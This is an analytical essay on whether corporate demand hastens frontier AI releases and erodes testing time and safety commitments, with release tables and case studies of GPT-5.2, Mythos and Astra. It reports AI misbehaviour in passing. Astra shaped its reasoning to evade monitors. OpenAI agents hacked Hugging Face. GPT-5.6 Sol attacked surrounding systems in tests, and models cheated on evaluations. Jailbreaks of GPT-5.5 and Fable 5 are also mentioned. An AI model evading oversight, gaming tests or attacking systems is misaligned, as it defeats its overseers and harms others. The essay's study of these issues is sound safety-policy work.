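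A player who won or tied could still lose everything. The probability was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. In a nine-round race with a maximum of 90 per cent, two players who always chose Safe would each earn 59 points, while two who always chose Unsafe would each earn about 7 on average. Participants in such races still often chose Unsafe.

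The researchers' first main prediction was that participants would be more cautious when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no significant difference. Their second was that a separate test of participants' willingness to take risks would predict how they played, but it did not.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was a reaction to the rival. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players also seemed more likely to choose Unsafe when they were behind. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead.

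The evidence is weak for the effect in the paper's title, that players who fall behind are more likely to choose Unsafe. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The estimated effect was reversed after a player's own Unsafe choice, when players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The evidence that players react to rivals is stronger, but both findings came from a search through the data after the planned tests had failed.

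Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition itself made people less careful. Participants also risked only their own points, whereas a developer's failure may harm people who had no part in the decision. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) later ran the same game with frontier AI models as the players and found that the models followed more extreme policies than people did.

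### When more demand makes AI safer

In Gan's model, speed depends on how demand is divided between the winner and the other developers, not on the total amount. If the prize and the value of each developer without it both double, every possible choice is worth twice as much as before, so the best choice stays the same.

The table starts with a prize of 3 and a value of 1 for each of the three developers, a total of 6. It then doubles the total to 12 in different ways. The last two columns come from Gan's results for prizes that make up a quarter, a half and three quarters of the total.

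| How demand grows | Prize | Each developer's value without the prize | Research share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| Both parts double | 6 | 2 | 50% | 75% |
| All the growth is shared equally | 3 | 3 | 8.4% | 49% |
| All the growth goes to the winner | 9 | 1 | 95% | 81% |

If new corporate customers spread their spending over several developers, each developer has more to lose in a catastrophe and less to gain from finishing first. If those customers all go to the leader, the race speeds up. In practice, customers do some of both. Most large companies use several families of models, which leaves income for developers that are behind, but GPT-6 Astra's quick gains in September were a large reward for selling a better model.

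Customers can also pay for safety directly, as they do in Tsoy's model, but only if they suffer from an AI's mistakes and can tell which AI makes fewer of them. The developer must also receive enough of the benefit to justify the expense. These conditions are most likely to hold for errors that customers can find in their own work, as when an insurer checks summaries against 500 closed files, and least likely for a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

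## Whether corporate demand changes release dates

Premise 3 is that developers release models sooner than they would without corporate customers. Testing this requires both the planned and actual release dates, and developers rarely publish the planned ones. Reporters have found a rough planned date for one important model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For most others, the evidence is what managers wrote to staff or told investors, and how often new models appeared.

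### What would count as evidence

The best evidence would be a release that a developer brought forward soon after losing corporate business, with the original date on record. Even then, the cause might be unclear, because a rival's new model can attract both corporate customers and consumers in the same week, and the developer may be trying to keep both.

Internal documents show what managers feared before they knew the outcome, although a memo meant to rouse staff may exaggerate the danger. Anthropic filed its prospectus under the Securities Act of 1933, which lets investors sue over false or misleading statements. This discourages lying, but it also discourages leaving out a risk, so companies tend to list every one their lawyers can think of. A warning that something "could" reduce revenue is therefore weak evidence that it has ever changed a decision.

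A rise in release frequency is weaker evidence for Premise 3, which is about the wait between finishing a model and putting it on sale. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 90 days and puts each one on sale 40 days later. If better research lets it finish one every 45 days and the wait stays at 40 days, customers see twice as many releases, but each finished model takes just as long to reach them.

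### OpenAI's code red and GPT-5.2

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. The model overtook OpenAI's on LM Arena, a website where visitors vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. On 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT", he wrote (Fortune, 2025). He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and delayed work on advertising and autonomous agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025).

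A code red at OpenAI is an order to drop less important work and concentrate on one goal. Mark Chen, the company's research chief, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that it had declared several before. *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) lists the Chinese developer DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude among past threats.

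GPT-5.2 was ready by the week of the memo. Tom Warren of The Verge reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* that OpenAI had planned to launch it later in December, but that pressure from competitors had moved the date forward to 9 December. It went on sale on 11 December. Since the original plan was also for December, OpenAI released it at most 20 days early. According to the dates in 9to5Mac, GPT-5.2 came 29 days after GPT-5.1, which had come 97 days after GPT-5.

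OpenAI denied part of this account. Fidji Simo, who runs its products, said the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular", according to Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*. OpenAI also said that selected customers had been testing the model for several weeks, which would mean it was complete before the memo. Both accounts can be true, because a company can spend months building a model and still change the launch date at short notice. Simo's denial concerned the code red, so Gemini 3 could still have prompted the change.

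Sam Schechner and colleagues reported in the Wall Street Journal that some OpenAI employees asked for a later release so they could have more time to improve the model, but executives overruled them. The article, reproduced by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter and doesn't mention a request for more safety testing. Staff had also complained in 2024 that OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 too early, according to Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*.

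The memo was mostly about consumers. Altman wanted to get ChatGPT to the top of LM Arena by training it on users' ratings of its answers, a method that had already increased the number of daily users. He delayed agents, which are largely a business product, to free up staff.

The Journal reported that OpenAI executives expected GPT-5.2 to bring new momentum "particularly among coding and business customers". The early testers Kahn names were all companies, including the legal AI firm Harvey and the online shopping platform Shopify, and OpenAI promoted the model's scores on professional tasks in law, accounting and finance. OpenAI planned a separate model for January with better images, more speed and a better personality, which sounds much more like an answer to Gemini's popularity with consumers.

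OpenAI also had reason to worry about corporate customers. Menlo Ventures had just estimated that companies were spending more on Anthropic's models than on OpenAI's, which OpenAI disputes. Two days before the release, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told a conference that the company was concentrating on business adoption (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*). Kahn and colleagues quote him as saying, "I wake up every day and think about enterprise". These statements and OpenAI's later investment in Codex show that the company wants corporate customers, but they don't explain a particular release date.

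Most likely, Google's launch of Gemini 3 alarmed OpenAI, mainly about ChatGPT, and OpenAI responded first with a nearly finished model aimed at businesses. Without corporate customers, OpenAI would still have wanted to answer Gemini 3, but it would have had less reason to hurry this model, because better spreadsheets and legal analysis do little for people who use ChatGPT for everyday tasks such as finding recipes. Corporate demand was probably one cause of the earlier release date, though perhaps not the largest.

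Gemini 3 hurt ChatGPT less than Altman had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT* (2025). Managers choose release dates based on the business they expect to lose, so records of actual losses may understate the pressure they were under.

### What Anthropic told investors about delay

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its capability gains compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company also acknowledged that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models and that customers can reduce their usage relatively quickly, according to Mills' *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026). Together, these statements amount to premise 3.

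That is as close as any developer has come to stating the premise in a legal document, but Anthropic was describing what might happen and didn't connect any actual release date to its customers. The one delay it described came before training, when it put off the first phase for a new frontier model by more than a month while it improved its defences against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A late start usually means a late finish, so the delay had a real commercial cost, which Anthropic accepted despite depending on corporate income.

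Anthropic cites its rivals as the reason it won't slow down alone. In February 2026 it removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", as quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Mowshowitz similarly concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

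Rivals could matter to Anthropic because they would take its customers and because they might handle very powerful AI less carefully than Anthropic believes it would. The second reason would apply even if Anthropic had no corporate customers. Kaplan's remark doesn't show how much each reason matters.

### Releases from 2023 to 2026

The table lists the main text and coding models from the three developers. It leaves out most small models, and cheaper versions launched in the same month as a larger one. It includes only some of Google's 2026 models.

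| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Claude (March), Claude 2 (July), Claude 2.1 (November) | GPT-4 (March), GPT-4 Turbo (November) | PaLM 2 (May), Gemini 1.0 (December) |
| 2024 | Claude 3 (March), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June), revised 3.5 Sonnet (October) | GPT-4o (May), o1 (September) | Gemini 1.5 (February), Gemini 2.0 (December) |
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Claude 4 (May), Opus 4.1 (August), Sonnet 4.5 (September), Opus 4.5 (November) | GPT-4.5 (February), o3 (April), GPT-5 (August), GPT-5.1 (November), GPT-5.2 (December) | Gemini 2.5 (March), Gemini 3 (November) |
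| 2026 | Opus 4.6 (February), Opus 4.7 (April), Opus 4.8 (May), Fable 5 (June), Opus 5 (July), Fable 5.1 (September), Opus 5.5 (by October), Fable 5.2 (November) | GPT-5.4 (March), GPT-5.5 (April), GPT-5.6 (July), GPT-6 Astra (September), GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Gemini 3.1 (February), Gemini 4 (by December) |

The months for Opus 4.6 to 4.8 come from *AI Releases Are Accelerating...Even More?* (2026). Where a developer offered a public preview first, the table gives the month of the preview. This choice can shift a date by months. For example, Zero Shot Press' *The Model Avalanche* dates GPT-4 Turbo to April 2024, five months after its preview.

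The average gap for a year is the number of days from the last release of the previous year to the last release of that year, divided by the number of releases. For 2023, the count starts at the first release in the table. The market shares are Menlo's estimates of companies' spending on model APIs.

| Year | Anthropic: gap | Anthropic: share | OpenAI: gap | OpenAI: share | Google: gap | Google: share |
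|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 126 days | 12% | 237 days | 50% | 210 days | 7% |
| 2024 | 112 days | 24% | 156 days | 34% | 186 days | 12% |
| 2025 | 80 days | 40% | 91 days | 27% | 171 days | 21% |
| 2026 | 44 days | – | about 70 days | – | – | – |

Menlo's series has no comparable figure for 2026. Anthropic had more business customers than OpenAI from April, according to Ramp's payment data. OpenAI won back spending in September with GPT-6 Astra.

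Other counts show a sharp acceleration too. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) tracked the flagship models of seven developers and found that the average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. The same developers released 23 models in the first half of 2026, or about one every eight days.

Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) also cites the average time between new benchmark leaders, calculated over the latest five record-holders. That gap fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026. In the first half of 2026, releases became more frequent while record-setting ones became rarer, so some of the acceleration consists of smaller improvements.

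### Why the figures don't settle the cause

Anthropic and OpenAI both released models faster between 2023 and 2025, although Anthropic's corporate share more than tripled and OpenAI's nearly halved. These two cases are weak evidence that corporate demand speeds up releases, because demand could explain faster releases whether a company was trying to keep customers, as Anthropic was, or win them back, as OpenAI was. Google's share also tripled, but the gap between its main releases hardly changed.

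A stricter test is whether Anthropic, the developer that depends most on corporate customers, sped up most. It didn't in 2025, when OpenAI, then mainly a consumer business, shortened its average gap between releases by 42 per cent and Anthropic by 29 per cent. In 2026 Anthropic shortened its gap by 45 per cent and OpenAI by about a quarter, as the corporate explanation would predict. But that difference depends on counting Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which belong to a cheaper line than Fable. Without them, Anthropic's average gap in 2026 is 58 days, a reduction of 27 per cent, about the same as OpenAI's.

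*Plotting AI model release cadence* shows the same contrast, with OpenAI and Anthropic speeding up their releases while Google's pace stayed nearly flat through 2025. Google then sped up sharply in the second quarter of 2026, although it relies on corporate AI customers less than the other two do. According to the analysis, the chart doesn't prove a cause.

Releases can also increase demand, because good models win customers. Anthropic launched Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and its share doubled that year. A developer that releases often may therefore gain share without any customer having hurried it. Funding could also increase both releases and share, because a developer that raises more money can train more models and hire more salespeople. With only three developers, which watch each other closely, and three or four years of data, there are too few independent observations to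 separate these possibilities statistically.

### Other explanations

Faster research probably explains much of the rise in release frequency. Improvements increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a developer can refine an existing model and sell it as a new version without repeating that training, the longest step. Anthropic's version numbers fit this account. The company went from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 in about four months, whereas Claude 2 and Claude 3 were eight months apart. The research group Epoch AI cautions, however, that frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is.

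Research can explain why there are more models to sell, but only a competitor or a deadline can explain why OpenAI changed the release date of a model it had already finished.

Competition for consumers and publicity has affected release dates since before corporate revenue was large. Anthropic and OpenAI launched Claude and GPT-4 on the same day in March 2023. In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o a day before Google's annual developer conference, as Beebom notes, and the model became the default in ChatGPT. But competition for consumers didn't always determine the date. That same year OpenAI's technology chief, Mira Murati, reportedly held back a search product and a voice mode for ChatGPT because they weren't ready.

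Plans to sell shares may also have hurried some releases. Anthropic filed confidentially to go public on 1 June 2026 and launched Fable 5 eight days later. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) reported that whichever of the two companies listed first would gain an advantage in securing chips, data centres and staff. On 1 September, while both were preparing to sell shares, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was coming soon, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Fable 5.2 went on sale on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

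Such coincidences can often happen by chance. If a developer releases a model every 44 days on average, nearly a quarter of dates will fall within ten days after a release. New shareholders also have little direct power over Anthropic's decisions. A company owned by Anthropic's co-founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the directors. Investors can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money for computing power.

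Competition from Chinese developers has changed at least some release dates. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. But DeepSeek has kept to a steady pace of about one release a quarter, according to *Plotting AI model release cadence*, so its releases can't easily explain why American developers kept accelerating. Competition from cheap Chinese models also overlaps with corporate demand, since companies are among the customers who might switch to them.

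### Which releases fit best

GPT-5.2 fits the corporate explanation best. OpenAI reportedly moved the release earlier, partly because of business customers, and managers reportedly rejected a request for more time. But the date moved by 20 days at most, while OpenAI's average gap between releases fell from 156 days in 2024 to 91 in 2025. One rushed launch can't account for a drop that large, although many small changes might account for part of it.

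Fable 5.2 is the next best candidate for a release that corporate demand sped up. After GPT-6 Astra's gains in September 2026, Anthropic was reportedly considering releasing its next model earlier. Fable 5.2 arrived 69 days after Fable 5.1, compared with 84 days between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. This is the order of events we would expect if premise 3 is true, and Anthropic is the developer most exposed to corporate customers. But Anthropic hasn't published an original release date, the model it considered releasing early may have been Opus 5.5, and the share sale gave it another reason to release something new by November.

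Several releases don't fit the idea that corporate demand sets release dates. GPT-4o's timing is easier to explain by Google's conference and the competition for consumers. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos off general sale in April 2026, when companies would presumably have paid for it. In June, it took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within days of launch because of the US government (Fortune, 2026). Google let almost eight months pass between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 while its share of corporate spending was rising, and Gemini 3 was good enough to alarm OpenAI.

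## Whether faster release weakens safety margins

Premise 4 is that sooner release leaves a thinner safety margin. Outsiders can observe five parts of the margin, at least some of the time:

- the days of testing before release;
- the access that outside testers get;
- the completeness of the published safety report;
- the safeguards in place at launch;
- the strictness of the developer's rule for delaying a release.

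Since 2023, outside testers have had less time to test models and developers have loosened their rules for delaying releases, but the safeguards on the most capable models have become stronger.

### Testing time

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of new models from months to days. Its eight sources were OpenAI staff and outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Testers had six months to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and they found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a reasoning model OpenAI was about to release. One person testing o3 said OpenAI had been more thorough when the technology mattered less.

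Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". A few days later, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that OpenAI could now improve models without long new training runs, so it had built automated tests "that can keep up with this faster cadence", alongside slower investigations by experts.

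Testing can be shorter without being weaker if automated tests find the same problems in less time. But automated tests find only what their designers thought to look for, and people took two months to notice some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities. Those people were new to the work, so an experienced team with ready-made tests might now notice the same abilities much sooner.

For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used Claude to collect the access times that developers and testers have published, and checked some by hand. The table lists most of the access times for OpenAI and Anthropic. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology, and the UK AI Security Institute is a government body.

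| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Invited experts | About 2.5 months before launch |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
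| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The sharpest drop in outside testing time came before the Financial Times story. Outside testers had months with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but METR had six days with o1-preview. METR's time with OpenAI's models then rose to three weeks for GPT-5, even though OpenAI was releasing models more often. Anthropic's record fits premise 4 better. The UK institute had eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6, just as Anthropic began releasing models almost twice as often.

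The list covers only models with published access times. It also leaves out the developers' own tests, which make up most of the testing. Developers rarely disclose how long those tests take.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends at least 20 working days for most evaluations of severe risks. Of the models in the table that were released after GPT-4o, only GPT-5 could have met that standard. METR received the model on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before its release, though METR's access may have ended before then.

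Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time. Anthropic released the model without Apollo's assessment. This is probably the clearest published case of outside experts not doing a test because a release was near.

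By July 2026, some testers were getting days to test a model instead of the weeks they used to get, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Many also had to share a connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limit.

### Access and what testers can learn from it

Giving evaluators more access doesn't always bring clearer results. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received both the final model and a version without the usual safeguards, along with the model's unedited reasoning. But its measurement of how long a software task the model could complete still depended heavily on how METR handled the results. METR also needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff before publishing.

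Testers rely on developers' goodwill because developers don't have to give them access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side", and that this leads to short testing windows and limited access. A tester who complains loudly about a three-day window may lose access next time.

The UK institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness and that other outside testers had confirmed this. But the institute couldn't properly check the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Lack of time may not have been the reason, but OpenAI released the model without waiting for the institute to try to break its safeguards again.

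Published safety reports have held up better than testing time. Developers still release these reports, called system cards, with most major models. OpenAI disclosed unfavorable results when it released GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra could better control the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and it sometimes evaded them when OpenAI told it to.

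Stronger safeguards can also hinder independent testing. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Anthropic's Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Others withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would have stored them.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of frontier AI, according to Bengio and colleagues. The strictest rule in these plans is usually that the company will delay a model if its safeguards aren't good enough. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made their rules depend partly on what other developers do.

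OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability in an area such as biology or hacking needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

The same update added an exception allowing OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Before doing so, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The reasoning is that withholding a dangerous ability protects fewer people once it is on sale elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause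 drew criticism.

Suppose safeguards were rated from 0 to 10 and OpenAI's were at 8. If a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards at 5, OpenAI could go down to 6 but not to 4. If the rival had the same clause, OpenAI's move to 6 would give it no reason to go below 5. The clause therefore lets the least careful developer set the minimum for everyone else, though it doesn't start endless rounds of cuts.

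Anthropic's earlier, stricter policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The February 2026 revision separated what Anthropic would do regardless of other companies from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it "cannot commit to following [...] unilaterally".

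According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. An appendix lists the cases in which the company still makes a promise.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
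|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead with a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is under control |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds them |
| One competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
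| A close competitor has weak safety measures | None listed |

The appendix doesn't cover the situation in the last row, where customers are most likely to hurry a release. A developer with a long lead can wait without losing much business, but waiting loses the most business when a rival's model is about as good and already on sale. Anthropic has not promised to wait in that situation.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth much. Anthropic argues that a promise it couldn't keep under pressure would have protected nobody, and that regular public risk reports, with outside reviewers, will protect people better.

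The policy also gives commercial pressure as one reason Anthropic now publishes safety goals. Publishing them is meant to make sure the work gets done, even though it "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". The policy doesn't name corporate customers, although they supply most of Anthropic's revenue.

A company can still act cautiously after loosening its safety rules. Six weeks after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic kept its most capable model off general sale.

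### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for action against catastrophic risks from AI, grades developers' safety practices twice a year. For the July 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Among the eight companies also graded in December 2025, four grades fell, three stayed the same and one rose. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+.

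The three leading companies scored highest on sharing information, where Anthropic got a B+ and the other two got a B-. They scored lowest on preparing for AI that could escape human control, where none got more than a D+. The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, which they called "moving goalposts".

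Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the experts share some of the institute's worries about advanced AI. A different panel might therefore have graded more generously. The French developer Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt. The index uses evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so it leaves out Fable 5 and Astra.

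The ranking of the top three companies fits poorly with the claim that corporate demand reduces safety. Anthropic relies most on corporate customers and got the highest grade, while Google relies on them least and came third. Three companies are too few to show that business customers improve safety, and Anthropic's founders made safety part of the company's identity before it had many customers. But any pressure from customers hasn't been strong enough to push Anthropic's grade below its rivals'.

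### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic said it had no plans to make the model generally available.

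Instead, Anthropic offered the model to selected organisations through *Project Glasswing* (2026), so that they could repair their software before attackers got similar tools. The eleven launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. By June about 200 organisations were taking part, according to *Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated.

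Anthropic wanted better safeguards before selling a model as powerful as Mythos to everyone, and planned to try them first on a less dangerous model. It began selling Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to general customers on 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for selected organisations. Separate programs screened each prompt to Fable 5, and the older Opus 4.8 answered many of those that looked dangerous. CodingFleet reports that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, and that outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one.

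Three days after the launch, the US government made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 because of a jailbreak. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, saw little reason for alarm, since experts can jailbreak any model with enough effort. If he is right, the withdrawal is stronger evidence of the government's caution than of a flaw that longer testing would have caught.

Sam Altman suggested that Anthropic held Mythos back as a sales technique, and Transformer quotes him comparing it to announcing a bomb and then selling the shelter. The model brought Anthropic a lot of publicity, and many of the selected organisations were its customers or cloud partners. But Anthropic gave up sales to thousands of other companies for two months, and the UK institute's tests, which found GPT-5.5 almost as good as Mythos at carrying out cyberattacks, suggest that the danger was real.

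OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale in April, the same month that Anthropic held Mythos back, and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests. Anthropic's restraint then protected fewer people, because attackers who could get past OpenAI's safeguards had a similar tool. Both companies anticipated this situation in their clauses on rivals.

### Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model with Critical ability can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements.

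Under a strict reading, OpenAI's framework required the company to halt development until it had specified what safeguards a Critical model needs, but some work on Astra continued while OpenAI was still writing those requirements. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed Astra was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by 18 August the company was rewriting the framework itself.

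OpenAI had also paused one stage of training its newest models for two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it linked the slowdown to Astra's abilities and to the July incident in which its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. New programs monitored the models for signs of unauthorised behaviour, using about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work they monitored. A developer can therefore add to its safety margin by using more computing power for monitoring as well as by taking more time.

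On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical and said it had delayed parts of the release to strengthen its safeguards. In tests with known jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, without its usual safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of those tests, and Astra never did.

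Astra went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI promised that all paying ChatGPT users and companies using its API would get it within days. Only vetted security specialists could use its most advanced hacking abilities. The original release date isn't public, so the delay could have been anything from a few days to several weeks.

Neither delay seems to have done much commercial damage. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly in the spring of 2026, and businesses were soon spending a lot on Astra. Both companies might have earned more by releasing sooner, but these cases suggest that a developer can hold a leading model back for weeks and still win customers.

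Corporate customers may even have gained from the wait. Companies with software to protect have good reason to want a new model before hackers get it, and Glasswing gave such companies months to find flaws in their own software, though no published account shows that they asked for this. All three leading developers now reserve their models' best hacking abilities for vetted users, so most companies buy a deliberately less capable model, as Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes.

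### Concerns among staff

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" petition, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The petition's 1,224 signatories, all employees of leading AI companies, called on the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

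The petition is about AI that does AI research, and its signatories didn't ask anyone to postpone a product. It shows that many people inside these companies want to be able to slow down, but not that a particular model went on sale with too little testing, or that customers were the reason.

Staff can also push a company towards caution by leaving. Heidecke and several other senior safety staff had left OpenAI by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused. That month, Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

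Altman said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes acted against their intended goals, Axios reported. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who signed the petition, compared a coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for coordination to slow the race, according to Axios.

Unreleased models can already do damage, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", according to Axios. Some testers therefore want to examine models during training. Outside testing just before launch, whether it lasted a week or a month, would come too late to prevent this sort of accident.

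### Speed, customers or harder testing

Frequent releases make thorough outside testing difficult even if no developer wants to cut it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together released a model about every 27 days on average. A tester with one team that spent the recommended 20 working days on each model would need 28 calendar days per model, so it would fall further behind with every release, even if it tested nothing from Google. Testers could hire more staff, but few people have the necessary skills.

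Testing has become harder for other reasons too. Models increasingly cheat on tests, and many now score so highly on standard hacking tests that the results reveal little about their limits. The testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder hacking test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. More testing time alone wouldn't solve these problems. METR had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol but still got an unstable measurement.

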